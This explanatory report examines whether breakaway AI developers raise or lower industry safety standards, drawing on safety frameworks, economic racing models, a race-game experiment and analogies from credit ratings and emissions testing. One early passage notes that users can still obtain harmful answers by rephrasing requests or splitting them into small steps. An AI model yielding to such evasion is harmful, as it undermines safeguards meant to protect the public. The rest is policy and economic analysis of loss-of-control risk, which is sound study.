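# Do AI developers that break from a leading lab's safety rules raise or lower safety standards?

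## Who breaks from a leading lab's safety rules, and what would count as raising or lowering standards?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write text and code, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer. These companies wrote most of the safety rules they follow in this work. Several of them began when their founders disagreed over safety or control with the developer then ahead (the leading developer, or incumbent) and set up a rival. This report calls such a rival a dissenting developer.

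Some people think these rivals start a race to the top, in which one company's stricter practice leads others to match or exceed it. Others think they contribute to a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do, until all of them are less careful than they would like to be. The same company can do both in different respects, so whether it raises or lowers standards depends largely on what counts as a standard.

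### The rules

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as covering three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls. At "Critical", it halts further development until those controls meet a tougher standard.

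Levels of this kind are capability thresholds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's third safety level, ASL-3, in an early 2025 public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said a model crosses this threshold if an unskilled person could follow its instructions to do work towards a biological weapon that today takes something like a PhD in virology. Amodei thought that such a model, without safeguards, could raise the number of people able to do this from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

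A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). None of these protections is foolproof, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

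Developers report on all this in a system card, a document they publish with a new model describing its training, testing and limits. A developer might report that its testers could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it therefore added extra filters before release. Several companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards for this reason.

At first, no law required AI developers to have safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's SB 53 now sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks.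 Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how these laws will affect practice. They also point out that there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks.

### Four breaks

- In December 2015 a group that included Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI. Musk hoped it would be a counterweight to Google's dominance in AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
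- At the end of 2020 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because, he later said, they did not feel that its leadership took the dangers of the technology seriously. Anthropic (2021) announced itself the following May as "an AI safety and research company", with $124 million in funding.
- In July 2023 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI. He had complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), and AFP's *Musk launches xAI to rival OpenAI, Google* (2023) adds that he thought it irresponsible as well.
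- In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, as Hetzner (2024) reported. The company's own statement, Safe Superintelligence, gives it a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model meant to shield safety from "short-term commercial pressures".

OpenAI appears on this list once as the dissenter and three times as the company that others were leaving or attacking. By 2023 Musk was lamenting that OpenAI, which he had helped to found as a non-profit, no longer was one and was closely allied with Microsoft. Different labs can also lead in different ways. OpenAI was the company to beat after ChatGPT, but Williams and Freund write that many developers modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, so Anthropic, the dissenter of 2021, became the leader on written safety rules.

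Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are stricter dissenters because their founders thought the incumbent was too careless or too exposed to commercial pressure. xAI is a looser one, but that label needs qualifying because Musk rejected limits on what a chatbot may say and presented this as a safety plan. TechCentral reported that he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into it, and according to CMSWire, he argued that programmed morality can turn into its opposite. A founder can warn about catastrophe and still run a company with fewer rules, and Musk had called for a halt to AI development only weeks before he announced his rival to ChatGPT. xAI has since published its own framework.

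OpenAI in 2015 is harder to classify. No lab, including Google, had a safety framework to reject. In an email that OpenAI later released, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, which was strict for its time. The founders also planned to publish most of their work and share their patents. That seemed public-spirited in 2015 but looks riskier now, because a developer that lets anyone download a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model) can no longer enforce safeguards on it. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei favoured open models while they were small but worried about keeping them safe two or three years on.

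### Four meanings of "standards"

Developers' written promises are the easiest thing to count, and by that measure the industry has plainly improved since 2023, from no frameworks to a dozen. But the documents commit companies to very different things. Meta undertakes not to release a model that reaches its "High" level. NVIDIA's top tier requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, which is a much weaker commitment. The wording on a company's web page also binds it very little, and can change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's launch statement on the day it came out, and in that copy the founders want AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site has no "safely" in that sentence. The copy may have followed a different draft, and one missing word is not evidence of how OpenAI behaved.

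Standards can also be judged by the safeguards developers use, which may fall short of their promises or stay in place after a promise is dropped. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft, which is arguably more important. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing or releasing models until the required safeguards were in place, but Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. Its standards therefore fell that month if measured only by the policy document, but not if measured only by the safeguards.

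A third meaning is the practice of the least careful capable developer. For some dangers this matters more than any average, because someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one good model that will give it, whatever filters other companies use. A weak model with no safeguards adds little danger. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies, in a version from late 2025, that had signed up at Seoul and not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A missing document does not prove missing safeguards, so the list is only a rough guide to who is least careful. A looser entrant can lower this measure by itself if its model is good enough to use, but a stricter entrant can raise it only if the least careful developers copy it or a government forces them to.

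The last measure is total risk, the chance of serious harm from all the models together over a period of years. It depends on the other three measures, on the number of developers, and on pace, meaning how quickly dangerous abilities arrive compared with the means of controlling them. The founders of the stricter companies have acknowledged this. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". Stricter dissenters like these bring better rules into the industry, but each also adds a strong competitor, because they too are building more capable models. Amodei told Fortune that the group that left OpenAI shared an unusually strong belief that models would keep improving with more computing power, and Safe Superintelligence plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible"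 while keeping safety ahead.

Written safety policies can become stricter while actual protection gets worse. Suppose a company called Alder leads the field and has no written safety policy. At its current speed, it will build a model that can help novices make a pathogen in six years. A reliable filter for such requests needs four years of research, so the filter will be ready first. Then some of Alder's staff leave and found Birch, which publishes a strict policy against releasing a dangerous model without the best filter available. Alder's leaders are embarrassed and adopt the same policy within a few months. But the two companies are now racing, so the dangerous model arrives in three years instead of six. Two teams are also working on the filter, so it takes three and a half years instead of four. For six months, both companies comply with their policies while selling a dangerous model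 with a filter that clever users can get around.

In that story, total risk went up even though the number of written promises rose from none to two. That result depends on the numbers chosen. If the second team had brought the filter forward to two and a half years, Birch's arrival would have opened no such gap. The argument over dissenting developers is therefore partly about two speeds, and the speed of safety research is the harder one to estimate. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence even on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of the risks, so any claim about total risk is a judgement.

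### The industry nobody can observe

Even perfect data on all four measures would not show whether Anthropic's founding raised or lowered standards. That would require comparing today's industry with the industry as it would have been if the company had never been founded, which nobody can observe. It is also unclear what the founders would have done instead. They might have stayed at OpenAI and won their arguments, stayed and lost them, or left for universities.

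Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI since the split is a weak test of Anthropic's effect on safety standards, because AI companies copy each other. Amodei has called those years "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company, but he said in the same interview that other companies adopted Anthropic's framework within months and that Anthropic sometimes follows them. If Anthropic had raised OpenAI's standards to match its own, the two would now look identical, and anyone comparing them would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no effect.

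Other factors also affected standards in these years. Models became more capable, and in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because their own tests could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Evidence of misuse grew as AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their tools in cyberattacks. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two months after the first framework appeared, and in Seoul six months later. A company that published a framework in 2025 may have been imitating Anthropic, keeping a commitment it made in Seoul, preparing for European law or responding to its own test results. It was probably doing several of these at once.

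An analyst cannot simply subtract the other causes, because dissenting developers contributed to some of them. Williams and Freund say that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. If that is right, the first framework, Anthropic's, had part of its influence through the law. Removing the effect of regulation would then remove some of Anthropic's effect too, while leaving it in would credit Anthropic for rules that legislators might have passed anyway. Rising capability poses a similar problem, but it counts against the dissenters. If an extra competitor speeds up the field, then competition itself created some of the danger that prompted the new safeguards.

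The order of events rules out a few explanations, since a company cannot have copied a policy that did not yet exist. A company's own statement that it changed a policy because of its rivals is better evidence. Anthropic made such a statement in February 2026, when it argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not. A company has obvious reasons to prefer that explanation to a less flattering one, but it is a direct claim about cause, and outsiders can check it against what the rivals were doing at the time.

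## What do formal models say about adding a competitor?

Anthropic argues that a lab which slows down alone will fall behind. Economists have modelled this kind of incentive since the late 1970s, starting with patent races, in which the first firm to finish takes most of the reward and every firm therefore hurries. AI adds a complication, because one firm's hurry could cause a disaster that ruins its careful rivals too.

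*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The more valuable it is to finish first, the less reason a developer has to be careful. This is the simplest form of a race to the bottom, because a developer keeps the whole benefit of reducing safety while the danger falls on everyone. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that developers in a one-off game cannot watch their rivals and respond, so a race to the top is impossible in such a model.

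*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has since added market structure to the one-off game. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The assumption of a fixed pool fits a breakaway quite well at first, when the same researchers are split between two companies, but less well once the new company has raised its own money and bought its own chips.

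### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that later situation, in which each lab keeps its own computing power when another lab joins. The labs are passing through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (making models stronger) and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5%, so a lab chooses only how to divide the rest between customers and capability research. Putting more into capability research gets it through the period sooner.

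The danger in any month rises with how capable the models are and how fast they improve, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each dangerous stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months there. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one extra month of delay the "value of a month". In the main version of the model, this value is positive, and larger when labs are moving fast.

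A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them, so each has some reason to accept delay. If they survive, every lab keeps a basic value B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. With N labs, each will accept another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

which Gan calls the racing hurdle.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, 0.0025, so a reward loses a quarter of a percent of its value to the lab for each month of delay. N multiplies r because a lab's own models account for only 1/N of the industry's danger. With three labs, a lab that delays by a month bears the full loss from waiting but removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove, so the safety benefit has to be three times as large for the lab to delay.

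In the rest of the formula, κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. N−1 is the number of rivals a lab can take the prize from, and Π/(Π+NB) is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to gain.

Suppose the prize is worth three times a lab's basic value, so Π = 3B. With two labs, discounting adds 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 to the hurdle and the prize adds 0.075 × 1 × 3/5 = 0.045, for a total of 5.0% a month. With three labs, the hurdle is 0.0075 + 0.075 × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3%. With four, it is 0.01 + 0.075 × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6%. Most of the hurdle comes from the prize in every case.

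Gan compares racing to a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. Under this rule, no lab can get ahead of the others, and one of them wins the prize however fast they go, so the hurdle drops to r alone.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
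| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk. A fourth adds only 6, because by then the labs have taken all the computing power they can from their customers. The common rule in the table is far stricter than anything a government is likely to impose. The best rule that delays the end of the period by at most a year takes 30 months and still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

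Gan says these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The three-lab row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it.

The problem is much smaller under lower estimates of the danger. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and a racing lab's hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though they don't assume a full-speed race. If the chance from full-speed racing is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed 50% research share, because impatience and the shared danger would already push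 labs past that share.

The case for delay also depends entirely on safety knowledge growing with time. If it did not grow, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because delay would only add months of exposure. The same disagreement about two speeds decided the outcome for the imaginary companies Alder and Birch.

To isolate the effect of competition on the labs' choices, Gan's table holds the industry's total danger constant at any given research share, regardless of the number of labs. Each new lab therefore makes the existing ones less dangerous. For a breakaway that trains its own models, it seems more natural to let each lab add its own danger, and Gan tries that as well. The hurdle then peaks at about 8.3% with three labs and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, because more labs are sharing the prize. A fourth lab would therefore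 make the others slightly less hasty. But total risk still rises with each added lab in every case calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

### One careful lab among racers

A lab that breaks away to follow stricter rules might not race at all. Gan works out what happens if one of three labs restrains itself and the other two respond in their own interest. If the careful lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs. Milder restraint lowers the probability less, to 65% if the lab cuts its research to 5% and to 68% if it cuts to 10%.

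Two labs racing without a third carry a risk of 53%, so adding a third lab leaves the industry slightly worse off even if that lab does almost no capability research. The difference is small and partly reflects how the model counts danger, since each lab counts a third of its own danger when there are three labs and half when there are two. Still, it suggests that in this model a stricter dissenter can do much good only by changing what the other labs do.

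When one lab slows down, its rivals sometimes slow down too. They are now more likely to win, and their response depends on how much of what they hope to gain comes from winning. If most of it does, better odds leave them with less to gain from extra speed, so they slow down. If winning is only a modest bonus, better odds bring them closer to an even contest, where a month's lead matters most, so they speed up.

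When labs start level, a rival responds to another lab's restraint by easing off only if the prize (Π) is worth more than N(N−2) times a lab's basic value (B), where N is the number of labs. With two labs this threshold is zero, so a rival always eases off. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times the basic value, and with four, more than eight times. On this account, each extra competitor makes it harder for a lab to start a race to the top by example. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times the basic value, so with three labs a small act of restraint gets no response.

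A dissenter might instead persuade every lab to take safety more seriously, which is closer to the purpose of a published safety framework. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from their customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, almost exactly what it was with two labs at the original safety share. In this calibration, a third lab would have to get the whole industry to devote five times as much computing power to safety to cancel out the risk added by its own arrival. If it only got them to double the safety share, the risk would still be about 68%.

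The exact break-even point deserves little weight, but the comparison shows roughly how large a race to the top must be to offset the extra racing. Under a common rule, the same 25% safety share leaves a risk of only 4.1%, because the labs cannot respond by speeding up. This is why Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026, to do nothing about speed.

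### If every lab published its discoveries

In Gan's model, only a common rule or complete openness slows the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all advance together, and the prize gives no lab a reason to speed up. Each lab's research also advances every other lab's models, so each lab takes into account all the danger it would add by speeding up. The labs then settle on the same 0.06% average research share that a common rule would set.

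This gives some support to the OpenAI founders' 2015 plan to publish most of their work. In practice, though, a lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start in the meantime, and one that withholds some of its research still has a private reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings. And Gan is concerned with a loss of control over AI. Openness looks worse if the worry is that someone will use the published findings to build a weapon.

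### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks a research share and sticks to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and see what the other has done, which makes restraint more likely. Amodei's call that September for the industry to slow down partly motivated the paper.

In this model, a safety threshold representing the state of safety research and institutions rises at a constant speed g. A firm's capability can grow at a speed of up to 1, which is faster than g. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and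 fall with its rival's at a lower rate β.

In this model, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), the danger is too small to be worth avoiding, and firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1−g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, so the same firms with the same technology could end up racing or holding back.

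One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how racing can persist in the middle range. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead can slow to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, and then start racing again. Against a rival that never stops racing, this earns the firm 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start earns 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so the firm races. Both firms would do better if both held back, but neither gains by holding back alone.

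A firm's beliefs about its rival therefore matter a great deal in the middle range. A stricter dissenter could raise safety standards if the incumbent came to expect its own restraint to be matched, and a looser one could lower them by weakening that expectation. This is an extrapolation, because the model has only two firms and does not show what happens when a third enters.

Under their restraint strategy, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader decides how far to advance before it pauses and waits. Newcomers normally start behind, so a young lab that rushes to match the leader's models has not necessarily broken a tacit agreement to be careful. Its conduct after it catches up is much better evidence of whether it has. The strategy also requires the leader to give up its lead. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader never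 waits, because a pause would mean too much lost growth and further exposure to disaster.

Faster safety progress (a higher g) makes restraint easier to sustain. With the same α and β, and a constant hazard of 0.3 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, lasting restraint is impossible at g = 0.5 because the hazard is below the lower cutoff. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside racing. A dissenter that did a lot of safety research and shared it could help the industry in this way, even if its own models were no safer than anyone else's. But firms in the model can't affect g, so the analysis doesn't establish whether this benefit would outweigh the extra competition.

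Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can keep a new model private for a fixed time before deploying it. Restraint fails at low hazards however short this delay is, but can survive any delay at high hazards. At intermediate hazards, restraint can generally survive only up to a certain delay, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build too large a lead before its rival finds out.

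### Trust, and the rival who never stops

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of Fudenberg and Koh's two papers, comes closer to the question of adding a competitor. In its model, two firms each keep advancing until they stop for good, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward. They first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both know their rival is rational. The frontier then ends up at least as far out as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop.

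So a second firm never makes the industry stop earlier than a monopolist would, and it may push the frontier further. But if a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same proportion however advanced the firm is, the two limits coincide and two firms stop where one would. The argument for the upper limit also holds for more than two firms, so an industry with many firms need not race forever if each can see what the others are doing.

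That reassurance depends on fast information and mutual trust. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then add a chance that the rival is a firm that never stops, whatever the danger. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

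This suggests that a looser dissenter could lower standards before it releases anything. A founder who loudly rejects the leader's safety rules gives other labs reason to think the founder will never stop, and they may then see no point in stopping themselves. A stricter dissenter could likewise build trust by declaring its position, but only if rivals believe it. More transparency does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

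In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, discussed without equations when companies would cooperate on safety. They thought cooperation was more likely if companies trusted each other, if they all had a lot to gain from cooperating and a lot to lose from a general failure to do so, and if a company lost little by cooperating alone and gained little by cheating.

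These conditions match the later models fairly closely. κ in Gan's formula measures what a cheat gains, and in Fudenberg and Koh's work, restraint is possible only if the shared danger is serious. An additional lab makes trust harder to establish because the others have to guess one more company's intentions. Askell and colleagues also cite work on races without a finish line, in which a larger lead gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. A strong new rival would shrink that lead and leave the front-runner less room to be careful, whatever the rival's own rules were.

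### People playing the race

These models assume that companies respond to incentives roughly as the equations require. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a simple race game. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

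In each round a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward by one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who chose it only sometimes.

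Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A separate test of the participants' appetite for risk did not predict how they played either. The findings behind the paper's title came from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these predictions had failed.

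The paper's title overstates the evidence. In the fullest statistical model, each additional step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer statistically significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113). In simpler models that do not separate rounds by what happened in the previous round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. These results are weak support for the idea that a lab that falls behind will abandon its safety rules.

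The finding that players copy their opponents is more robust. In the fullest model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, and the effect held in every version of the model that included it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and don't establish causation. But if people do copy their rivals, they will copy caution as well as recklessness, so a newcomer's first moves could push an industry in either direction.

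This game is very different from the situation of an AI company. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that is central to the formal models. At the 10% setting, Unsafe was not a bad choice even for the pair, since two players who always chose it could expect about 61 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. Every game had two players, so the experiment could not test the effect of adding a third.

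In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with groups of two to five AI language models as the players. The effect of adding competitors varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the state of the race, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Founders who care and customers who pay

The labs in these models want only the profits they will earn if they survive. Many stricter dissenters claim to want something else, and Gan calculates a case close to theirs. If every lab still competes for the prize but takes full account of the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, capability research falls from 50% to 3.1% and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. If only one founder thinks this way, the results for a single careful lab are a better guide, and they are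 much less encouraging.

Caring about safety can also make a founder hurry. Someone who thinks rival labs are reckless has an extra reason to beat them, because winning keeps the technology out of their hands. In Gan's model, this amounts to a bigger prize. When every lab's prize rises from half to three quarters of what is at stake, they all spend the maximum 95% on research. Askell and colleagues treat companies that care only about profit as a worst case, because they think other motives rarely push against responsible development. That seems too optimistic about a founder who believes the world will be safe only if the right lab wins.

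Gan's model also counts the computing power that customers use but not the money they pay. A lab's chance of winning in the model depends only on when it arrives. If arriving early did not matter, the risk with three labs would be 12% instead of 75%. Askell and colleagues note that first movers often have no lasting advantage, since latecomers can learn from their mistakes and build on their research.

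If customers also preferred safer products, a careful lab could win by being careful, and its rivals would have a selfish reason to follow. This is the most straightforward way to get a race to the top, but it only works if buyers can tell which product is safer. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can when the product is a complex AI system. The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. A firm that pays for an office chatbot has good reason to care whether it leaks confidential files, but much less reason to pay extra so that a stranger cannot use the same model to make a pathogen.

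## What happened to standards in other industries when a rival standard-setter appeared?

In several other industries, a new rival has challenged the organisations that set or enforced a standard. In two of them, competition was stronger in some markets than in others, so researchers could estimate its effect on standards from a large body of data. Standards fell in some industries and rose in others, and the reasons for the difference matter more for AI than the results.

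### When the party being judged pays the judge

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers in the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings of company bonds in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to estimate how its growth affected the other two agencies' ratings.

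Incumbent credit rating agencies gave companies higher grades as Fitch, a rival, gained market share. A 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share of an industry's ratings went with an increase in grades equivalent to moving about one company in five up a notch, or one in nine after controlling for each company's finances. The grades also became less informative. Companies that S&P graded "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded "investment" where Fitch had 13% of the ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had 31%. Over the same range, the link between a bond's rating and the return investors demanded for holding it weakened by about a third.

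The companies being rated pay for the ratings and want high ones. A generous rating pleases the customer now but may damage the agency's reputation with investors later. Becker and Milbourn think competition shrinks the future profits that a good reputation protects, so an agency has less reason to guard it. The penalty for a generous rating also comes slowly, because many bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they are due. Ratings rose most for companies with more debt, which gain most from a good rating.

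Becker and Milbourn found no sign that their results arose because Fitch grew in industries where ratings were rising anyway or where defaults were unusually hard to predict. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for credit, and company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. But the default results rest on fewer than 200 defaults, and the most demanding version of that test only just reaches a weak level of statistical significance. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) have since challenged their overall finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, which also uses Fitch's market share, so it remains disputed.

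Competition doesn't always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies which found that ratings improved because S&P began issuing them alongside A.M. Best, previously the only agency. They also cite a study that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, though analysts differ from rating agencies because investors pay for their work indirectly and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient, so a lenient newcomer doesn't necessarily make the incumbents more lenient.

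New York's vehicle emissions tests are a clearer example of customers rewarding leniency. Private garages do the tests at a price set by the state, but they earn far more from repairs and want drivers to come back. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

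Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the car's age, mileage and model. That is small next to the average pass rate of 93%, but it means that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival that close. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and later ones had less. Similarly, in Gan's model of AI labs, a third competitor adds far more risk than a fourth.

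Two comparisons suggest that the garages were cheating rather than testing cleaner cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university, did not become more lenient when more garages operated nearby. And the effect appeared in cars built before 2001 but almost vanished in newer ones, for which the rules made it harder for a mechanic to cheat by wiping the fault codes from the car's computer just before the test. Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively prove cause, since garages choose where to open.

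They also conclude that newcomers led the race to the bottom, but their figures support a narrower claim. Pass rates rose with each nearby rival, and the rise was 0.22 percentage points larger for garages in their first year than for established ones. But with no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about one percentage point lower than an established garage's. A newcomer therefore became the more lenient of the two only when it had at least five nearby rivals, and the average was 1.6. Newcomers were generally stricter, but they became lenient faster as the number of rivals grew. A stricter AI developer's founding principles may likewise be a poor guide to how it will act under competition.

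AI developers have a more direct conflict of interest than the garages or the rating agencies because they test their own products. They also have discretion over the tests, such as how hard their staff try to get a dangerous answer out of a model. The difference between older and newer cars suggests that making tests harder to manipulate could prevent much of the harm from competition, even with the same number of competitors.

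Buyers are badly placed to correct the problem. A biologist notices at once when a filter refuses a harmless question, but cannot see how well the developer protects its model from theft. Customers may therefore notice a safeguard's inconvenience but not its benefit. Feedback on rare disasters is even slower than feedback on bonds. In Becker and Milbourn's data, no company rated AA− or above defaulted within three years, so a clean record could not show which of those companies deserved the rating. Similarly, a developer whose models have never contributed to a mass-casualty attack may have been careful or just lucky.

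### When critics compare the rules

In forestry, a rival standard-setter introduced looser rules, but the written standards on both sides still became stricter. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) recounts how environmental groups turned to certification after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Certification lets a company put a label on its timber if it manages its forests to a private standard. The environmental groups' scheme was the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The American forest industry's trade association set up a competitor, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), whose rules resembled the FSC's in some respects but were easier on industrial forestry.

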